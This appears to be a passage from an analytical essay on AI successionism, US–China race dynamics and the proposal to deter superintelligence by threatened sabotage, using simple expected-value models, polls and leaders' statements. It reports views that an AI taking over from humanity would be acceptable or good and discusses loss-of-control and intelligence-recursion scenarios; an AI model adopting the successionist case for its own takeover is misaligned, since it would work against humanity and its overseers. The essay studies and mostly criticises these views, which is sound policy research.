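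Sutton wants to judge AI succession from the universe's point of view. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people design AIs, which will design other AIs. He ranks this shift from copying to design with the formation of stars, planets and life. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton told the Wall Street Journal there is nothing sacred about humanity, and that it would be OK for humanity to lose its place if it really was holding the universe back.

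Sutton also told Patel that some forms of succession would be bad, and that people should be able to choose change instead of having it imposed on them. An AI that killed everyone would not give them that choice. But NUS News reported that, at an event in Singapore, he called the result of developing superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good", so it is hard to tell how much weight he gives to the bad outcomes.

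Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has stricter requirements. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. Consciousness has to survive, so a brilliant AI that felt nothing would presumably not be worthy. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviewed the astronomer Martin Rees, who is willing to step aside only if the AIs are conscious.

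Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he argued that thermodynamics favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that people should speed the process up. He wants intelligence and consciousness to spread to the stars, which he thinks will require non-biological bodies, and e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He doesn't worry that unconscious "zombies" will inherit the universe, because he expects conscious minds to outcompete them, whereas Faggella would want to check that the successors are conscious.

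At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Fortune (2025). This sounds similar to successionism, but he didn't claim that a bad outcome would be good, and his consolation requires only that he survive long enough to watch. He could watch just as well if someone else had built the AI. At the same event, he compared AI to a "super genius child" that people can make truthful and honorable by giving it the right values, Engadget (2025) reported. Someone who thinks this way has more reason to care who gives the AI its values.

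### Does it matter who builds the successor?

An impartial successionist doesn't care who builds the AI successor, but a partisan one wants it to have particular values and so has a reason to race against any developer who would give it different ones.

Suppose an AI either remains safe or takes over from humanity. A safe AI is worth 10 to everyone, whoever builds it, and a world without advanced AI is worth 0. Most people value a takeover at −90, while an impartial successionist values it at −10. A partisan values a takeover by their own AI at −10 but one by a rival's AI at −90. The table shows the highest takeover risk each would accept from their own AI in two situations.

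| | If the alternative is no advanced AI | If the alternative is a rival's AI with a 20% risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 10% | 20% |
| Impartial successionist | 50% | 20% |
| Partisan successionist | 50% | 100% |

The impartial successionist is much more willing than most people to build AI when the alternative is that nobody does. But if a rival is going to build one anyway, the impartial successionist accepts no more risk than anyone else would, and would let the rival go first unless their own AI was at least as safe. For the partisan, leaving it to the rival is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. A certain takeover by the partisan's own AI is also worth −10, so the partisan will accept any risk to be first.

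Real builders also want money and fame. An impartial successionist who therefore values their own safe success above a rival's will accept more risk than most people would to get ahead of that rival. An impartial successionist would also be a poor partner in a pause. If advanced AI carried a 30% risk of takeover, most people would prefer that nobody build it, but the impartial successionist would still want somebody to.

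The best-known successionists seem mostly impartial about who wins. Sutton told Patel it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) also argues for decentralized cooperation and against centralized control based on fear. Verdon wants many competitors because he thinks progress depends on variety. Although he has no reason to care who wins, he does have a reason to hurry, and a developer who hurried for the same reason would put pressure on careful rivals.

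Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expected machines to "share our goals and values". This view sides with humanity as a whole, and it gives no reason to favor one company over another unless their machines would differ in how far they shared those goals and values. Under Faggella's standard, a developer would have a reason to race only if its rivals seemed likely to build an unworthy successor.

The clearest partisan comes from a scenario Harris made up, in which the boss of DeepSeek dies comforted that the god he built speaks Chinese. There is thus little direct evidence of this kind of successionist, the kind who would do the most damage in the race models. Such a builder would have good reason to keep quiet, since an open admission would alarm regulators and staff and might make rivals hurry too, so we would expect silence whether or not such builders exist.

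### How common is the view?

Faggella has held several symposia on the subject. In June 2025 Wired described one at a San Francisco mansion with about a hundred guests. Another took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter, who attended on condition of naming only the keynote speakers, found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

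Attending the event doesn't show that a guest favored an AI successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, though Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed with him. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to upgrade people, and not everyone accepted the successionist label. One biologist wanted AI to direct its own merger with humanity and expected only a select group of people to make the transition.

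A researcher from a major AI company went further and told the reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. This is fairly direct evidence that at least one person at a leading lab holds the view, though we don't know his name or how much influence he has there. His reasoning applies equally to rival labs' AIs, since those labs train their models on much the same text.

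In the Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore summarizes, David A. Price calls people with this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, told Price that few people hold the belief but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but this was his impression and not based on a count. Landymore points out that Sutton, the most distinguished advocate in the essay, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. Page did run one. Max Tegmark recalled him arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, which fits Musk's story of the "specieist" insult.

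The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't measure how many are successionists. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked how likely the long-run effects of human-level AI were to fall into each of five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. But because the question gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, a researcher who expected and welcomed humanity's replacement by a worthy successor would have had to mark that future as bad or ignore the example. A better question would describe the successor and ask whether its takeover would be better or worse than having no advanced AI.

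Vox's reporter thought the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant. That is probably right, but the public's answers would depend on whether the question described people dying, choosing to upload their minds, or gradually having fewer children. Moravec's scenario, in which humans retire on Earth, would presumably be more popular than the extinction the lab researcher was prepared to accept.

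### The private remarks Harris reported

Harris's claim that AI leaders would accept replacement relies largely on private conversations. On The Diary Of A CEO, he read out a friend's account of interviews with people at the top of AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, many retreated to determinism, then to the claim that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and finally to the belief that this would be good anyway. They wanted to meet a being more intelligent than any they had encountered. They also felt they would "die either way", so they preferred to light the fire themselves and see what happened.

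These are the friend's words, and they combine what many people said into one account. We don't know how many of those people gave all three answers, or whether any of them ran a company. The host, Steven Bartlett, called the account a perfect description of the private conversations, but he had said earlier that he usually heard about such conversations from a friend who had been in the room.

Harris also described a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. Asked about a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia, the co-founder said he would "clearly accelerate". Harris didn't make clear whether he heard this himself. Bartlett replied that a friend had told him almost the same story about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". This only weakly corroborates Harris's account, because both men may have heard about the same conversation.

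Even if the co-founder said exactly this, the story leaves out what he thought would happen if he declined the gamble. A rival might take it instead, or nobody might build the technology. If he was comparing the gamble with the second outcome, his critical risk is at least 20%, which makes him far more reckless than Arthur Compton was about the atomic bomb.

That doesn't make him a successionist. Harris added that some builders hope AI will let them live forever. Someone who cares only about their own lifespan, and expects 40 more years without AI, 1,000 with a good one and none after a disaster, would accept up to a 96% risk of disaster, even if they thought the AI that replaced humanity was worthless. Bartlett offered another explanation, from a billionaire friend who knows several company heads. The friend said they put the danger well above 5% but felt trapped in a race. A reliable pause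 could release people who feel trapped, but it would disappoint those who hope to live forever and those who welcome a successor.

We can partly check how Harris interpreted one remark, because Musk made a similar one in public. Harris said Musk was "justifying racing to our collective suicide" by deciding he would rather be there if it all went wrong. In the version Fortune reported, Musk was explaining how he had reconciled himself to a bad outcome he thought unlikely. If Harris read as much into the private remarks, the speakers may have been less enthusiastic about replacement than his account suggests. His reports are a good reason to ask AI executives directly how they rank these outcomes, but we can't tell from them how many would welcome a successor.

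### Would a successor be worth having?

Successionists usually start from the idea that experience matters wherever it occurs. If an AI could be conscious, and could enjoy richer lives than ours across many star systems, it seems arbitrary to them to prefer humans because of their chromosomes. They add that humans have always changed and will be very different in a million years with or without AI. Vox's reporter accepts this last point but argues that things are valuable only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

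Another weakness of Verdon's argument is that it infers what people ought to do from what the universe tends to do. One reader of his notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will help other living things grow. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, that doesn't give her a reason to die.

Patel also challenged Sutton's suggestion that people could think of AIs as their offspring. Patel said that future Nazis would be our descendants too, and that wouldn't make us comfortable handing them power. He wanted people to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children to be honest.

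In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors even if they weren't trying to do what humans want. He defined an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

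Christiano's rough guess was that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value that humanity had lost by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He considered only what such an AI would do with the rest of the universe, leaving aside what would happen to people on Earth.

Guessing that an AI takeover would be worth a quarter as much as aligned AI hardly changes how much risk a person should accept. A person who values aligned AI at 1, a world without advanced AI at 0.9 and a takeover at 0 has a critical risk of 10%. That rises to only 13% if they value a takeover at 0.25, but reaches 50% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9, where the AI meets Christiano's definition of a good successor. Successionism therefore makes a builder reckless only if the builder is confident that the successor would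 be nearly as good as an aligned AI, or thinks poorly of a world without advanced AI. Sutton seems closer to the second position, since he told Patel that the current situation is "pretty bad".

Christiano thought people were too quick to compare AIs to children. He thought a corporation was an equally good comparison, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also argued that if an AI can suffer, we should treat it well, but it doesn't follow that we should be happy with whatever it would do with the galaxies. He feared that people would confuse these two issues more often once developers could make AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic.

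Even so, Christiano argued that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His example was a civilization that evolves inside a computer simulation and takes control of the real world when it is nearly as advanced as its creators. If every civilization allowed this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to run a 10% risk of extinction. The creators could first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, so that only generous civilizations benefited. He admitted that the plan was implausible and that many people would find the argument insane. The argument is also hard to apply to real AI. The simulated people seem trustworthy largely because they evolved much as we did, and an AI that a company trained to do useful work has a very different history.

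Christiano concluded that people should still try hard to build an aligned AI, because they could hand over control later if they decided it was right. A handover to an unaligned AI would probably be irreversible. Russell had made a similar point when he preferred tyranny to extinction because a tyranny might end. Forethought, a research organization, has published a more favorable view of succession. In this view, people should aim for a future that includes handing important moral decisions to AIs, and the main danger is the wrong kind of handoff. People who hold either view have a reason to slow down until they know what kind of AI they have built.

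Concern for digital minds can also make a takeover look worse. An AI with no interest in preventing suffering might create vast numbers of suffering minds to do its work. Anyone who thought this was likely could consider a takeover worse than extinction, and would then accept less risk than someone who thought AIs felt nothing.

### Why the view might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism would appeal to people whether or not it is true, though he thinks it is false and dangerous. He starts with people who know the arguments that AI could destroy humanity and are helping to build it anyway, which makes them uncomfortable because they want to see themselves as good. They also dread becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually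 makes life better. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir addresses all of this, because it lets them think of themselves as heroes and see the loss of humanity as progress.

According to Kulveit, such a story can arise without anyone designing it. People recombine ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice between species, and Moravec's image of machines as our children. The combinations that relieve the most discomfort then spread. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AGI development and to grow as AGI approaches. AIs may add to it by claiming to be conscious and to deserve rights.

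The friend's account that Harris read out fits this explanation quite well, because the interviewees reportedly retreated to successionism only when pressed. Moravec's own belief fits it less well, since he was writing in the 1980s about machines he expected to be decades away. Kulveit treats such older writing as a source of ideas that later helped the view spread, and his theory doesn't need to explain why Moravec believed it.

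One critic replied that Kulveit was psychoanalyzing his opponents before answering their arguments, and that a very similar essay could explain the spread of AI safety. Kulveit agreed that he had some of the same concerns about pessimism over AI. The criticism is fair on the question of whether successionism is true, because people can reach a correct belief for self-serving reasons. Kulveit does argue against successionism directly in an appendix. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. He also argues that humans could become much wiser, and would then be better able to decide whether to hand over control. Finally, he accuses successionists of defending the mild claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then using it to justify the forms that are likely if nobody intervenes.

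If Kulveit is right about the psychology, a race can change how bad catastrophe seems to a player, which the models in earlier sections treat as fixed. Builders who feel trapped in a race may come to mind its worst outcome less, which would make them more willing to take risks and leave their rivals feeling more trapped. But Kulveit notes that successionism is one of the less common ways for builders to relieve this discomfort. They can also decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for "the good guys" to develop AGI first. Builders who decide the latter become Tan's would-be saviours, who race because a rival's AI seems more dangerous, and they may be just as hard to restrain as partisan successionists.

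## What American and Chinese leaders and publics say about losing the race or losing control

Governments, like Kulveit's builders, can tell themselves that it is better for the good side to reach AGI first. Harris thought that Beijing and Washington were equally unwilling to build AI they couldn't control. To check this, we would want each government to say which it considers worse, a rival's victory or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and cannot be stopped. Officials almost never make that comparison. They usually talk about only one outcome, say how likely it is, or ask the other side for something.

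| Date | Speaker or document | Position | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | A shared aim, with no ranking |
| Oct 2026 | Wang Yi, China's foreign minister | Both countries have a duty to keep AI under human control | Bargaining for joint rules |
| Sept 2026 | Xi | AI must always stay under human control | Names one outcome only |
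| Sept 2026 | Trump | The warnings are about "things that won't happen" | Probability |
| Nov 2025 | Alex Karp, head of Palantir | A surveillance state is better than a Chinese victory | A ranking, but not of loss of control |
| July 2025 | China's action plan on AI governance | AI should be safe and controllable, under global rules | Bargaining |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | America must win the race | Names one outcome only |
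| May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | Unsure about a pause, because China might not pause | Close to a ranking, but depends on a belief about China |
| Jan 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, Chinese vice premier | Nobody accelerates confidently without working brakes | Neither: treats safety as an aid to speed |

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though the United States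 had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before they met (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A government that cared only about winning could accept both commitments, because neither, as announced, limits how capable an AI either country may build.

Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese State Council called an "AI Dialogue". The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. In both, the governments promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American wording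 is therefore not evidence that Washington is especially worried about AI that greatly exceeds humans.

The September summit was the first time Trump and Xi had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper interpreted as opposition to guardrails.

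Xi's concern wasn't invented for this summit, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023. But a government can repeat a phrase for three years without giving anything up. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks also mentioned jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Those words describe harm that people do with AI, which a government could fear without expecting any AI to escape human control.

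In October Wang Yi used almost the same words as Xi and added that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). A government would ask for such rules if it feared losing control of AI, but also if it was behind and wanted a say in what the leading country is allowed to do.

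Trump had been more explicit on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the risks. If Trump believes that loss of control won't happen, his wish to race doesn't show how bad he thinks it would be. He is also one of Tan's would-be saviours, because he claims that winning reduces the danger.

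Other American politicians disagreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but also feared losing the edge over China, and didn't say which mattered more. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. In May, senior officials had been "spooked" by the newest models but could not agree on a response, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player, which leaves out substantial disagreement in the American case. They list this among their model's limitations, since a governing party also plays a game against its domestic opponents.

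### What Americans said about losing in 2025

Karp's company sells data-analysis software to the US government, so he has a commercial interest in what he says about surveillance and China. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* reported the ranking in the table. Humans remain in charge in both outcomes he compared, so we can't infer from his ranking how he would rank loss of control.

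Some of Alex Karp's other remarks come closer. In June 2025 he called AI dangerous and said that "either we win or China will win" (Newsio's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* (2025)). In November he said the world's chance of survival rises as America becomes more dominant (Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025)), which is the saviour's belief again. He also said the United States must "absorb a lot of risk" in the race, which could mean anything from wasted investment to extinction.

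Karp also warned of "far fewer rights" if America is not in the lead and named lost privacy as the primary risk, UnHerd reported. Taken literally, this makes defeat bad but far better than human extinction, which implies a low critical risk. Someone who holds that view and still wants to race must think that catastrophe is unlikely, or that the rival would cause it anyway.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, says the United States and its allies must win. It also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. But the plan presents this research as a way to make AI usable in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It doesn't consider whether the country should ever slow down to keep AI under control.

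American officials also disagree about what winning means. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, measured it by market share. That would be a reason to sell more American technology to China, and the administration was then planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there. Amodei said at the same event that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". A government convinced that the loser would be subjugated would be unlikely to sell its rival chips, so the planned sales suggest that, at least in 2025, the administration thought less was at stake than it implied in its speeches.

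Vance came closest to answering the question directly. In a May 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be escaping human control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might be enslaved by AI under Chinese control.

This answer depends as much on what China would do as on what Vance wants. Suppose he values a safe American victory at 10, a joint pause at 0, Chinese domination at −40 and loss of control at −90. His critical risk is then 50% if the alternative to racing is Chinese domination, but 10% if the alternative is a joint pause. If he put the risk of losing control between those two figures, he would support a pause that China joined and oppose one that it didn't.

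The vice president's answer was also more open than the usual American line, because he treated a pause as conceivable. In another interview, with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, he sounded much less hesitant. He compared falling behind in AI to carrying muskets against an enemy with M-16s, and said it was "full pedal to the metal" (Blaze News).

### The Chinese texts and their translation

Ding Xuexiang also used a driving metaphor, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said that a driver whose brakes aren't under control won't feel confident pressing the accelerator, and he warned against "disorderly" competition between countries ("reckless" or "chaotic" in some English versions). He presents brakes as something that lets a country go faster, whereas in the Oxford race model every increase in safety reduces speed. Someone who shares Ding's view need not choose between winning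 and safety, so we can't tell from his remark which he would give up.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in July 2025, three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by proposing a global AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Hosting it would give China influence whether or not the organization reduced any risk.

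One of the plan's principles is that AI should be *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "safe and controllable". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it can refer to an AI that acts against its makers, a leak of state data or politically unwelcome content. *Kekong*, "controllable", is also ambiguous. In Chinese technology policy it often appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, which means that a technology is homegrown and foreigners can't cut off the supply. An English reader can easily mistake a passage about dependence on American chips for one about rogue AI.

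The ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since Xi and Wang both specified *human* control. In September 2025, a standards committee directed by the internet regulator published China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework uses a separate word for loss of control, *shikong*, and names preventing it as a principle. Chinese officials have clearly taken up the idea, but it is much less clear how heavily they weigh it against falling behind.

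### What the public would choose

Americans have answered several polls about speed and safety.

| When | Who asked whom | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup, about 3,100 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
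| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, about 1,000 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the AI Policy Institute also favors caution, so each had an interest in the result. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead in technology. That makes the 80% more convincing, although the phrase "data security" may have drawn support from people who had never thought about losing control of AI.

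Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to corroborate the 64%. But Reuters reported that poll in May 2023, more than two years earlier, and it found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. People can believe that and still want their own country to build the technology first. Similarly, 43% told YouGov in 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, but that doesn't show what they would give up to prevent it.

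None of these questions includes Vance's problem. The Future of Life Institute and Gallup didn't ask people to suppose that China would go ahead regardless. The AI Policy Institute did mention being the first country, but it described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who feared China could choose caution for that reason. In Gallup's survey, most people also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. West Germans gave very different answers about war and communism when pollsters changed the alternatives, so a question about the United States pausing alone might well produce a much smaller majority, or none.

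Polls on whether people in China would rather risk losing the AI race or losing control of AI are hard to find. The nearest comparison is a 2024 Ipsos survey, reported in Stanford's AI Index, in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and respondents may have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. Even if the gap is real, it concerns how useful people expect AI to be, and people who like chatbots can still dread superintelligence.

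### Does a party that prizes control fear losing it to AI?

Harris reasoned that Beijing fears uncontrolled AI because the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. The Party's record offers some support for Harris. In 2020 it humbled Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticized financial regulators. It also requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before releasing them to the public. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and had to be safe, reliable and controllable.

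But a party that wants to keep power may fear defeat as well as catastrophe. Suppose it cares only about staying in power, which victory would guarantee and loss of control would end. Its critical risk is then the chance, by its own estimate, that an American victory would bring it down. If it puts that chance at 10%, it accepts up to a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if it puts it at 60%, it accepts up to 60%. In 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of all-round containment and suppression of China, so the higher estimate isn't far-fetched.

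Such a party would also consider human extinction no worse than its own fall. If it cared about the Chinese people as well, and valued extinction at −4 on a scale where keeping power is 1 and losing it is 0, its critical risk in the second case would drop from 60% to 12%. Wanting control therefore restrains a party less than it seems to. A ruling party is cautious if it expects to survive defeat or values something besides its own rule.

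Most of the Party's rules for chatbots concern what they tell people, and an AI that obeys the Party could make censorship and surveillance more effective. Meanwhile, Chinese companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Fortune (2025) described this combination as "pushing for control at home while promoting open-source AI abroad". China's leaders would probably have stopped the releases if they expected those models to escape human control. It seems more likely that they consider the danger from present systems small, as Trump does, however bad they think losing control would be.

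Harris's argument is stronger against the idea that Chinese leaders would welcome an AI successor. A party that won't let a billionaire challenge it is unlikely to take comfort in even a Chinese-speaking AI replacing it.

### Reasons to exaggerate

American leaders sound less worried about loss of control than Chinese leaders do, and each side has reason to sound that way. Sounding unworried can help the United States because if China believes that its rival will race whatever happens, it may decide it can't win and settle for less. Trump also has a domestic audience of investors and technology companies that dislike regulation. China trails in the most advanced models, so it gains from anything that slows the leader or loosens the limits on chips. The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue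 on AI* (2026). Negotiators could therefore raise AI risk and tariffs in the same talks.

Each side also suspects the motives behind the other's caution. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Former American officials recommended safety talks partly because the talks would offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade, according to Brookings. China may have cared more about bargaining than about safety, or the two foreign ministries may only have prepared differently.

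A call for human control should therefore change our opinion only slightly. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that China minds loss of control much more than the United States does. A government that minded greatly might issue such calls 95% of the time, and a trailing government that minded little might do so 80% of the time to slow its rival. Hearing the call would raise our estimate to 54%. An act that required sacrifice would be much more informative. If 30% of governments that minded greatly would halt a leading company's training run, compared with 3% of the others, a halt would raise the estimate to 91%.

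Neither government is known to have made a sacrifice to restrain its own AI development. China has not publicly offered to stop developing more capable AI if the United States does, and Trump has rejected a slowdown outright. So far, companies have made such sacrifices, as when OpenAI paused its training. The export controls cost American chipmakers sales, but they are evidence of enmity because they slow China and leave American developers free to continue.

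The record doesn't show that the two states differ in how bad they think loss of control would be. Trump's belief that it won't happen would explain his position, and being behind would explain China's, even if both thought it would be equally terrible. The evidence that American leaders mind losing the race more than Chinese leaders do is somewhat better. Vance spoke of enslavement, and Chinese officials have said nothing comparable in public about an American victory in AI. But the Party may fear such a victory just as much and see no advantage in admitting it, and the chip sales of 2025 suggest that American talk of enslavement was partly rhetoric.

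Differences within the United States are easier to document. Trump and Jeffries publicly disagreed in the same week about whether to slow down, and most of the Americans Gallup polled preferred safety rules to speed. The next election could change the American position on a pause more than anything the two governments have said to each other has.

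## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A state that can't rely on its rival to slow down might try to stop the rival's project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers would do this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

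Any great power could make the threat or be its target. If the United States seemed close to using AI to dominate everyone else, China or Russia would sabotage the American project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A state that started one a few months early might reach superintelligence while its rivals still had ordinary AI. Rivals would also have reason to stop a recursion because people would be especially likely to lose control of AI during one.

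The threatening state is supposed to escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, only as a last resort, strikes on data centers. Each step shows how seriously the state takes the project and raises the risk of war for both sides, much as in Powell's models of brinkmanship. To make escalation more predictable, the proposal's supporters want states to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, to build data centers away from cities, and to let each other verify what they are doing.

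### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to hurt an opponent after it acts, and deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make the act fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment. A retaliatory strike can't undo the first one, but an enemy that expects retaliation has a reason not to attack.

MAIM relies mainly on denial. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a rival disrupts the project before it is finished. The developer doesn't need to know who attacked it, since anonymous sabotage can also stop it from getting superintelligence.

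Hendrycks and his co-author compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia all have them. Sabotage between these countries could start a war, so MAIM also involves some deterrence by punishment.

### What each side has to prefer

The argument needs two rankings, which a simple model can express. Call the state building superintelligence the developer and its rival the threatener. Both value a world without superintelligence at 0. The threatener loses L if the developer succeeds in building superintelligence, and loses X in a war. An attack starts a war with probability r, stops the project without a war with probability s, and otherwise fails. If war also ends the project, the threatener prefers to attack when

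$$(r+s)L > rX.$$

The left side is the loss that an attack prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of war.

For the developer, let U be the value of building superintelligence, allowing for the chance that it goes wrong, and let I be the cost of the project. X is now the developer's own loss from war. If the developer expects an attack with probability a, it prefers restraint when

$$a(r+s)U + arX > U - I.$$

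The first term, the effect of denial, is the part of the prize the developer expects to lose. The second, the effect of punishment, is the expected damage from war. The right side is what the developer would gain if its rival left it alone.

Suppose both states value victory at 40, domination by the other at −40, and war and loss of control at −100 each. Superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. Then L = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46, and U = 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26. The project costs 6. An attack has a 10% chance of starting a war and a 70% chance of stopping the project quietly.

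The threatener would attack, because attacking prevents a loss of 36.8 and carries an expected loss of 10. The developer would gain 20 if left alone, and an attack would reduce that payoff by 30.8 on average, so it holds back if it thinks an attack is at least 65% likely. The threatener considers war more than twice as bad as its rival's superintelligence, so it couldn't credibly threaten to start a war, but it can credibly threaten sabotage because sabotage will probably work without causing one.

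The table changes the example in one respect at a time, except in the last row.

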